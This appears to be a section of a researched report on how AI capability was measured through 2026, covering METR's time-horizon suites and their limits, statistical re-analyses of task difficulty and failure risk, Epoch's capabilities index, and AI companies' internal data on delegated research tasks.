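*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depend on this second kind of evidence. The companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. In early 2025, low scores on hard benchmarks could still provide such limits. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 was succeeding on more than 80% of METR's tasks, and the researcher estimated that it could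 reliably do all but about a dozen of them.

METR's own assessments had also depended on upper bounds. It had projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. Its estimate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was longer than that, and the upper limit of the estimate, 55 hours, was about four times the projected worst case and well beyond the longest task METR could use to check it.

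An upper bound on a model's time horizon is harder to establish than a lower bound, although in principle it takes no more tasks. Five failures in five unrelated tasks show a success rate below 50% just as five successes show a rate above it. However, a model may fail because the task is broken, the scaffold is badly designed or the computing budget is too small, and it might succeed once someone fixes the problem. Cheating and leaked answers can also invalidate a success, but an evaluator can look for them in the record of the attempt. It is harder to show that no better set-up would have turned a failure into a success.

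In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to quickly find an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities by testing it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it could not find an upper bound without developing more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task, the results looked roughly in line with the existing trend, and Anthropic had shared a small amount of supporting information.

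This judgment is reasonable, but the tests alone could not have supported it. METR acknowledged that it would need more time, evaluations and information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background trends. In its November summary for Mythos 5.2, METR again described full automation of AI research as unlikely while acknowledging uncertainty.

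Anthropic had faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.6. According to the METR researcher's essay, the model had reached the maximum score on tests that Anthropic used to rule out a higher risk level for earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. The METR researcher noted that outsiders might distrust a company's survey of its own employees.

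The author predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the strongest models. Harder tasks could restore an upper bound for a time, but the author pointed out that searching for one assumes that AI systems are not yet dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous, an accurate test will not produce a reassuring upper bound, however many long tasks the test contains.

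## Mid to late 2026: independent statisticians re-examine the scale

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes should therefore take as much improvement as raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In March, METR tried other curves for individual models. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used METR's results for 26 AI models to check how human time relates to difficulty across the whole suite.

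Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Letting difficulty bend

Their method comes from item-response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question from the same set of answers. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks:

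log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a slope shared by all models. If θ is the logarithm of human time, the equation becomes METR's logistic curve with a fixed slope.

Nguyen and Fithian instead let θ follow a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end. The data determine where the spline is steep or flat, but it can never fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average. The fuller of their two versions also lets each task, and each family of related tasks, be harder or easier than its length suggests. METR had tried splines in March without improving its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline for each AI model, whereas they use one spline for all 26.

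To test the new curves, the statisticians split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions predicted better than the fixed-slope logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

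A flat stretch of the curve makes time horizons in that range very sensitive to small differences in success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. A gain of two percentage points would move its time horizon to 30 minutes, and a loss of two points would move it to two minutes. On a logistic curve with the shared slope of about 0.84 implied by METR's March figures, the same 15-fold increase would require the success rate on tasks at the old horizon to rise from 50% to 91%. The new curves substantially changed the time-horizon estimates for six models in this range, and some new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

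For the strongest models, the new curves and the fixed-slope curve nearly coincide. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon should therefore stay close to the 8 hours 20 minutes estimated in March with a fixed slope, rather than the 12 hours estimated with its own slope. But this agreement is not independent evidence about tasks longer than 16 hours, because all the curves rely on the same five tasks in that range. The type of spline they used continues in a straight line past the longest task, so it provides no more information than METR's formula about what happens beyond 30 hours.

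Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the same line. They sketched how the relationship might bend again after one day. If difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 200 hours, a slightly better model's time horizon could jump from 30 hours to 200. If difficulty rose steeply after 30 hours, time horizons would barely grow even while models improved a lot.

### Checking a longer suite for bends

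They recommend publishing two plots alongside time horizons. The first shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with the spline running through the points. It also includes a straight line with the slope at which human time would account for half the variation in difficulty. Where the spline is at least as steep as this line, human time is a useful guide to difficulty. METR's suite passes this test overall but fails it for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

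The second plot shows how the predicted success rate at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, changes as companies release newer models. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so a model with a 15-minute time horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute time horizon at tasks of any length.

An evaluator with longer tasks could add lines for 30, 60 and 120 hours. If the last two nearly coincided, an increase in a model's time horizon from 60 to 120 hours would indicate little about its ability. Finding such a bend would require many tasks at those lengths, because with only a few, one unusually easy family of tasks could make the curve look flat.

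### What survival curves predict beyond the last task

Other analyses tried to explain why success falls with task length. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the risk of failure is constant over the course of a task, which would make the 50% time horizon a half-life. The risk might be constant because a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt.

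In Hamilton's Weibull fits, κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. A κ below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. More capable models had a lower risk overall, but their κ was not consistently lower.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the suggestion that the risk is constant. He was convinced by finding that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him. Its long 50% time horizon and ordinary 80% time horizon had led him to expect a κ closer to the human value, but its κ was similar to that of other models. Ord thought the data for any single model might be too noisy to explain this.

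The choice of curve matters most for tasks far from the 50% point. The table extends three curves that all cross 50% at 12 hours. The Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) and the logistic curve (slope = 0.84) are almost equally steep at 12 hours.

| Task length | Constant risk | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 89% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours (end of TH1.1) | 18% | 30% | 32% |
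| 60 hours | 3% | 16% | 21% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 0.006% | 3.5% | 10% |

The Weibull and logistic curves differ by at most about three percentage points for tasks of one to 30 hours, so METR's results can hardly be used to distinguish them. In Hamilton's comparison of 14 AI models, each curve fitted better for seven. Yet for a task of one working month, the logistic curve predicts almost three times the success rate of the Weibull curve. An evaluator would need roughly 100 unrelated month-long tasks to tell the two apart reliably. For a task of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the predicted success rate is about 1% with the logistic curve and one in three million with the Weibull curve.

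The curves also differ on very short tasks. Ord noted that the 99% time horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's Weibull fits than on the logistic ones. He slightly preferred the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible in advance, but considered 99% time horizons deeply uncertain.

The 50% time horizon is less sensitive to the choice of curve, even when it lies somewhat beyond the suite. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of two-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through both points crosses 50% at 59 hours, and a Weibull curve crosses it at 50 hours. A constant-risk curve that matches only the 16-hour result crosses it at 31 hours. The gap between the logistic and Weibull estimates is small compared with the uncertainty from having only five tasks of 16 hours or more. However, using either of those two curves to predict how often the same model could complete a month-long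 project would be risky.

### Why falling risk may come from differences between tasks

In November 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that METR's success curve cannot establish that the risk of failure falls during a task, because the same curve can result from some tasks being riskier than others. A falling risk would give some reason for optimism about long tasks, since a model that had got through the difficult beginning would be relatively unlikely to fail later.

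In a made-up example, half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The risk of failure stays constant within each task. The model succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If its one-hour success rate had applied to each of 16 consecutive hours, it would have completed less than 1% of the 16-hour tasks. It does much better because almost all its successes at that length are on tasks with the longer half-life. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and 16-hour results has a κ of about 0.53, which looks like a steep fall in risk within each task.

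Zhao proved a more general result for tasks whose risks differ by an unknown factor. A success curve with a κ of 0.6 is compatible with any κ of 0.6 or more within the individual tasks, so the risk could be falling, constant or rising. The logistic curve has a similar limit. If the 80% time horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% time horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, all three possibilities remain. If it is more than a quarter, the risk within tasks must be rising, provided that the logistic curve is right. METR's revised horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 20 minutes at 80% and 55 minutes at 50%, give a ratio above a quarter, but the slope for a single model is too uncertain to prove much.

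Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts at tasks of a given length. If it has the same chance of success on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never the others, both attempts will succeed half the time. The agreement between attempts therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

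Under Zhao's assumptions, if the risk of failure were constant within tasks, the time horizon for succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found that the four-in-a-row horizon on TH1.1 was shorter by a factor of only 2.39. This corresponds to a κ of about 1.6 within tasks, meaning that the risk rises as the task goes on. Hamilton's curves seemed to show the opposite.

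But this calculation also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's results cannot confirm that, because each task has only one length and METR scores only the final outcome. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous answer by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps.

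Zhao found the same effect in three more experiments with new chains, one of them on another model, gpt-oss-20b. That model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the chain was twice as long. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Arithmetic chains are very different from METR's software tasks, and both models are far weaker than the ones near METR's limit, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the experiments show that a model can fail steps at the start of a long task that it would have completed if the task were shorter.

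This undermines attempts to predict a model's success on a 60-hour task from how its risk of failure changes during 16-hour tasks. The first 16 hours of the longer task may already be harder than a 16-hour task. Evaluators could test this by scoring long tasks at fixed checkpoints and by preparing shorter and longer versions of some of them that begin the same way.

### Errors in the human times

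All these analyses depend on how long the tasks take humans, and for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a robustness check that recalculated METR's time horizons, allowing for the uncertainty in these estimates, the small number of people who attempted each task, and failed attempts.

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons |
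|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's time | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Estimates rise by 28–47% |
| Make all times too long or too short by the typical difference between people | Estimates change by a factor of 2.3 |

Doubling times barely changed in any version. The intervals widen so little because random errors in individual tasks partly cancel out. An error shared by all the tasks would not, so if the people METR timed were much faster or slower than typical professionals, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could become about 5 or 28 hours. But such an error would multiply every model's time horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged.

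Counting failed attempts would raise the 12-hour estimate to between 15 and 18 hours. This would not necessarily put Opus 4.6 above METR's 16-hour limit, because the correction also increases the lengths assigned to the tasks. The limit reflects a shortage of tasks that the model fails, and changing those lengths does not change how many tasks it fails.

METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which could change the estimated doubling time. The measured times for harder tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the newest models' time horizons would be too short relative to those of older models. If correcting this doubled Opus 4.5's time horizon on TH1.1 and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between the two models would fall from 151 to 131 days. Overestimated lengths for tasks that nobody was timed on would have the opposite effect, so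 the direction of the overall error is unknown. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether stronger baseliners were given harder tasks, and asked METR for it.

### Whether a doubling is always the same amount of progress

Even perfect human times would not make each doubling an equal gain in ability. After METR corrected its curve fitting in March, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. In hours, this improvement was larger than all previous progress in AI, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The size of the latest step looks very different on the two scales, although the data and the order of the models are the same.

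The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that doublings are not all equally difficult for AI. They may seem the more natural unit because the time people need for a task tends to grow by multiples as it gets harder, but that does not establish how difficulty grows for AI. Other scales have the same problem. Ten extra points on a benchmark may be easy to gain in the middle of the scale and very hard near the top. An index that combines many benchmarks needs its own assumption about how success rates translate into ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore recommends checking what the units mean before using a score to judge the size of an improvement. It also suggests following specific milestones or comparing examples of different models' work side by side.

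Item-response theory does provide equal units of one kind. In the analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds of success on every task by the same factor, whether the task takes a minute or a day. When they rescaled these abilities to match METR's plot as closely as possible, the two sets of figures were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). In this sense, METR's time horizons measure ability well, even though some are inaccurate as statements about task length. The match is close because the flat stretch covers only a small part of the suite and each ability estimate draws on results from all the tasks.

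This answers the objection only for tasks like METR's, and only if one slope suits all the models. Multiplying the odds of success by a fixed factor also may not be equally useful at every level. Raising a model's success rate from 50% to 90% and raising it from 90% to 98.8% both multiply the odds by nine, but the second improvement might let a company stop checking the work. And if METR's suite gained many tasks in a range where difficulty didn't rise with task length, or rose unusually steeply, the relationship between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon could stop being linear.

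Many practical questions do not require equal units of ability. A safety team that wants to know whether a model can complete a week of work unsupervised needs its success rate on week-long tasks, not a measure of how much better it is than its predecessor. Forecasts of when models will reach that length do not require equal units either, though they assume that the past trend in time horizons will continue. Claims that AI progress is accelerating depend more on equal units. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* could not separate steady from accelerating growth on METR's existing tasks. A flat stretch beyond 30 hours could also make time horizons accelerate even if ability, measured in odds, kept rising at the same rate.

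## Mid to late 2026: other measures used in place of time horizons

Once METR's suite could no longer place the strongest models, evaluators and forecasters turned to other measures. One was Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which works much like the item-response analysis of METR's tasks, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. In its simplest form, a model's score on a benchmark is

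s = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model doesn't need to take every benchmark, as long as enough models have taken more than one.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks and the older one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on the older benchmark, so its ability is 2. It scores 50% on the newer one, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model B takes only the newer benchmark and scores 88%, so its ability is 4. It would have scored about 98% on the older benchmark, which is too close to 100% to measure its ability well. Because model A took both benchmarks, Epoch can stop using the older one and still place new models on the same scale.

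This is much cheaper than extending a suite like METR's, because nobody has to time people on the new questions. But measuring the strongest models still requires a benchmark that they often fail. In the example, raising a score on the newer benchmark from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to a model's ability, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. Epoch has since changed its method to give better-justified estimates of this uncertainty, as Barry describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

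### Converting an index score into hours

To convert the ECI into hours, a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against the ECI score, using models that have both, and then uses the line to estimate a new model's time horizon from its score. The new model's score is measured, but if all the models used to fit the line had time horizons below 16 hours, nobody has observed how scores and hours are related above that point.

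Errors grow along such a line. In a made-up example, two models are 15 points apart on an index and have time horizons of 1 hour and 12 hours. A third model scores another 15 points higher, so a line through the first two gives it a time horizon of 144 hours. If the second model's time horizon is really 8 hours 20 minutes, as the fixed-slope analysis suggests for Claude Opus 4.6, the prediction falls to 69 hours. Using the two ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 and 66 hours, would give predictions of 28 hours and about six months of non-stop work. A real conversion uses more models, which reduces the error, but the models nearest the limit strongly influence the line and have the least certain time horizons.

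An early test of the conversion used Anthropic's own version of the index to predict time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview. The predictions were 2.3 times METR's estimate at 50% success and 1.8 times its estimate at 80%. METR's 50% estimate was too uncertain to rule out the prediction. The 80% comparison is more informative and suggests that the conversion overestimated time horizons, though by less than a factor of two.

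Forecasters sometimes treat the ECI and METR's time horizons as independent evidence of faster progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, objects that the two may share a measurement error, because people write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Converting a score into hours can't correct for a shared error or for this difference between tasks.

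### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

An index can also measure the pace of progress without being converted into hours. METR used one this way in an assessment, published on November 5, 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

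METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

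Part of the evidence came from models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, a reader could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. The two readings give different forecasts because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, keeps adding points every year.

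When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offered another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore have been getting the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten earlier. This would also explain the lower ratio for all developers, since their earlier period already included OpenAI's faster progress.

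METR agreed that factors other than AI assistance had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

The index cannot settle this disagreement because it measures how fast scores rise, not why they rise. Most of the evidence that might settle it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways.

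### Task lengths estimated by language models

Another way around the shortage of long tasks is to estimate how long existing tasks would take people. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as identifying a shape from a cloud of points, many of which are noise. Its creator could not afford to time people on them, so he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. Each score counted as a separate task, so each problem provided five tasks of different lengths.

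The resulting time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8 months). This doubling time is between METR's original estimate of seven months and its more recent estimates of about four.

The 38-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is much less reliable than the trend. The four language models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own estimates for three of the problems were about a third of the language models' estimates for a score of 25% and an eighth for a score of 95%. If he was right, the language models' estimates were most inflated at the high scores, which are the tasks that determine a strong model's time horizon. Rescaling all the estimates to match his own made the time horizons three to eight times shorter, which would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 5 to 13 hours. The doubling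 time changed only slightly, to 5.7 months.

Even accurate times might not have fixed the scale. Time horizons calculated from the high scores were shorter than those calculated from the low ones, so a task that takes a person ten hours could be easier or harder for a model depending on whether it requires routine coding or a clever idea. WeirdML is also one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so any agreement between the two is partly due to that overlap.

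### Records of what company staff delegate

Companies that build AI also have data from the work their own staff give to AI agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI calculates success rates from these sessions. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by length, leaving out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Its graph of success over time omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

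A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), updated the measurements. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The last two rows of the table are calculated here by drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale as the task length.

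| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% time horizon doubled every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% time horizon hardly changed. Both 80% figures are also extrapolations, but to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate them.

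Such records contain many real tasks, but staff choose which ones to delegate, and the mix changes. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If staff delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn what agents are good at and delegate 70% checks and 30% coding, the rate rises to 63% even though the agents haven't improved.

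The bias can also go the other way, because staff trust agents with harder work as the agents improve, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. So it is unclear whether the change in tasks made the improvement from March to October look larger or smaller than it was. An evaluator could find out by giving the October agents a sample of the tasks that staff delegated in March.

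The published success rate also excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed in 35 of 100 sessions, fail in 35 and have an uncertain outcome in 30, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

Results also depend on the definition of success. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Counting these assisted successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce an automated "research intern" that carries out some tasks of several days under human direction, while its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under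 supervision. By this measure, which relies partly on Claude's own ratings, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Google also published data on internal use. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but that the whole process had not sped up significantly.

### Naam's case against the converted figures

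The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal records with time horizons converted from the ECI. He argued that real work is much messier than benchmarks, which favor tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. At 80% success, the converted time horizons for the companies' models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

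The last two ratios imply internal 80% time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes calculated from the two success rates above. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted from the converted figures, and concluded that the gap was widening.

In an addendum, Naam responded to three objections: that the ECI might be the wrong index, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks staff delegate might be impossible.

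Anthropic's lead could explain why the ratio is so much higher for the best available model than for OpenAI's own model, but it can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal record with the converted horizon of an OpenAI model. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its staff get better results.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. People have completed many of METR's tasks, whereas a researcher at a company may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to use data it can't access. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much the time horizons would shrink if the agent's success on the possible tasks followed a logistic curve with the slope implied by OpenAI's October figures, 0.66.

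| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% time horizon divided by | 50% time horizon divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| 20% | No 80% time horizon exists | 2.2 |

A small share of impossible tasks therefore has a large effect on the time horizon at 80% success, the level Naam chose. It would also slow the growth of that time horizon, because better agents could not complete those tasks either. This may be why the 80% time horizon in OpenAI's data hardly moved while the 50% time horizon more than doubled. OpenAI's published success rates do not show how many failures came from impossible tasks.

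### How much of the gap comes from the ceiling

Leaving out the ECI is one way to test the objection to it. METR directly measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If OpenAI's agents in October were at least as capable as Mythos Preview had been in the spring, neither the conversion nor the shortage of long tasks can explain this part of the gap. If Naam used the same internal figure for both comparisons, the ratio of 33 corresponds to a converted time horizon of about 6.6 hours. Only the factor of about two between 3.1 and 6.6 hours then depends on the conversion, and some of that may be real improvement since the spring.

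The conversion accounts for much more of the ratio of 133. An 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours is almost nine times METR's figure for Mythos Preview. With the same slope, the 50% time horizon would be about 150 hours, five times as long as the longest task in TH1.1. METR could not have checked that figure with the suite it had in September.

Messier work, which also lowered success rates in the original 2025 study, probably explains some of the remaining 15-fold gap. METR's newer tests support this explanation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

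But the two sets of hours may also be based on people who know the code to different degrees. METR's contractors, who were new to its software, took 5 to 18 times as long to repair it as METR's own staff did. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. If 10% of tasks are also impossible, even the low end of that range would account for a factor of 14, almost the whole gap.

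Nobody has measured either factor in OpenAI's data, and METR's 80% figures are also disputed. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a converted time horizon should not be used to predict how often an agent will finish work delegated by a company's researchers. It is weaker evidence that agents are 33 times less capable than METR's measurements suggest. Timing contractors like METR's on a sample of the delegated tasks would put both sets of measurements on the same scale. METR took a step towards this in November by comparing its own costlier tasks with OpenAI's data.

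## November 2026: a suite with tasks of up to 200 hours

That comparison was part of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026. In it, METR introduced its third task suite, TH2, whose longest tasks would take a person about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The maximum in TH1.1 was 30 hours. METR also gave models a few tasks that require judgment and have no answer a program can check.

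METR combined results from TH1.1 and TH2 and found that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the time horizon by ten in a year. At the ends of the interval, the yearly factor is about five and a half (4.9 months) or more than 50 (2.1 months). All three doubling times are faster than the seven months in the 2025 paper, which gives a factor of about three. The new figure does not show that progress sped up during 2026, because TH1.1 had already given doubling times of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, both inside the new interval.

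TH2 restored some of the distance between the strongest models and the end of the suite.

| Suite | Model | 50% time horizon | Longest task | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 30 hours | 4.9 |
| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 30 hours | 2.5 |
| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 30 hours | 1.3 |
| TH2 | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 200 hours | 2.3 |

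GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about as far below the longest tasks in TH2 as Opus 4.5's was below the longest tasks in TH1.1 in January 2026, a few weeks before Opus 4.6 closed half the gap. With a slope of 0.84, a model with a 40-hour time horizon should succeed on only about 21% of 200-hour tasks, so METR can again observe the failures it needs for an estimate. But this does not make the estimate precise. On TH1.1, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half to 2.3 times the estimate. An interval of the same proportions around 40 hours would run from 21 to 91 hours.

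### How the choice of new tasks affects the trend

Models did worse on METR's costlier tasks than on cheaper tasks of the same length. If a model succeeds on half of the cheap 40-hour tasks but only 30% of the costly ones, then with a slope of 0.84 its time horizon is 40 hours on cheap tasks and about 15 hours on costly ones. The time horizon for the whole suite therefore depends on the mix of cheap and costly tasks. A fixed budget pays for more cheap tasks than costly ones, so evaluators with little money will tend to measure longer time horizons.

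*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online critique, describes a more general form of this problem. It points out that extending an old trend to longer tasks assumes that their difficulty follows that trend, whereas METR can make the long tasks it adds as easy or as hard as it likes. As with the move to TH1.1, the difficulty of these tasks could change the measured trend, because only the newest models' estimates depend heavily on them.

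METR compared its costlier tasks with OpenAI's records of the work that staff delegate to agents. In those records, too, agents perform worse than the original suite would suggest. Newsroom America noted that people disagree about what this gap means. The result for costlier tasks makes it more plausible that the gap arises because length alone misses much of what makes a task hard for AI. Other explanations remain possible, such as impossible requests in OpenAI's data or a classifier that assumes the worker already knows the code.

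### Lengths that nobody has timed

METR had formal baselines for only three of the new tasks and relied mostly on estimates for the rest. In an online comment about TH1.1, Barry had been surprised that critics did not say more about estimated task lengths, and had predicted that the problem would grow as tasks became harder to baseline.

Random errors partly cancel out, so an error shared by all the tasks is the greater danger. For example, experts who imagine a five-week project might consistently allow too little or too much time for wrong turns.

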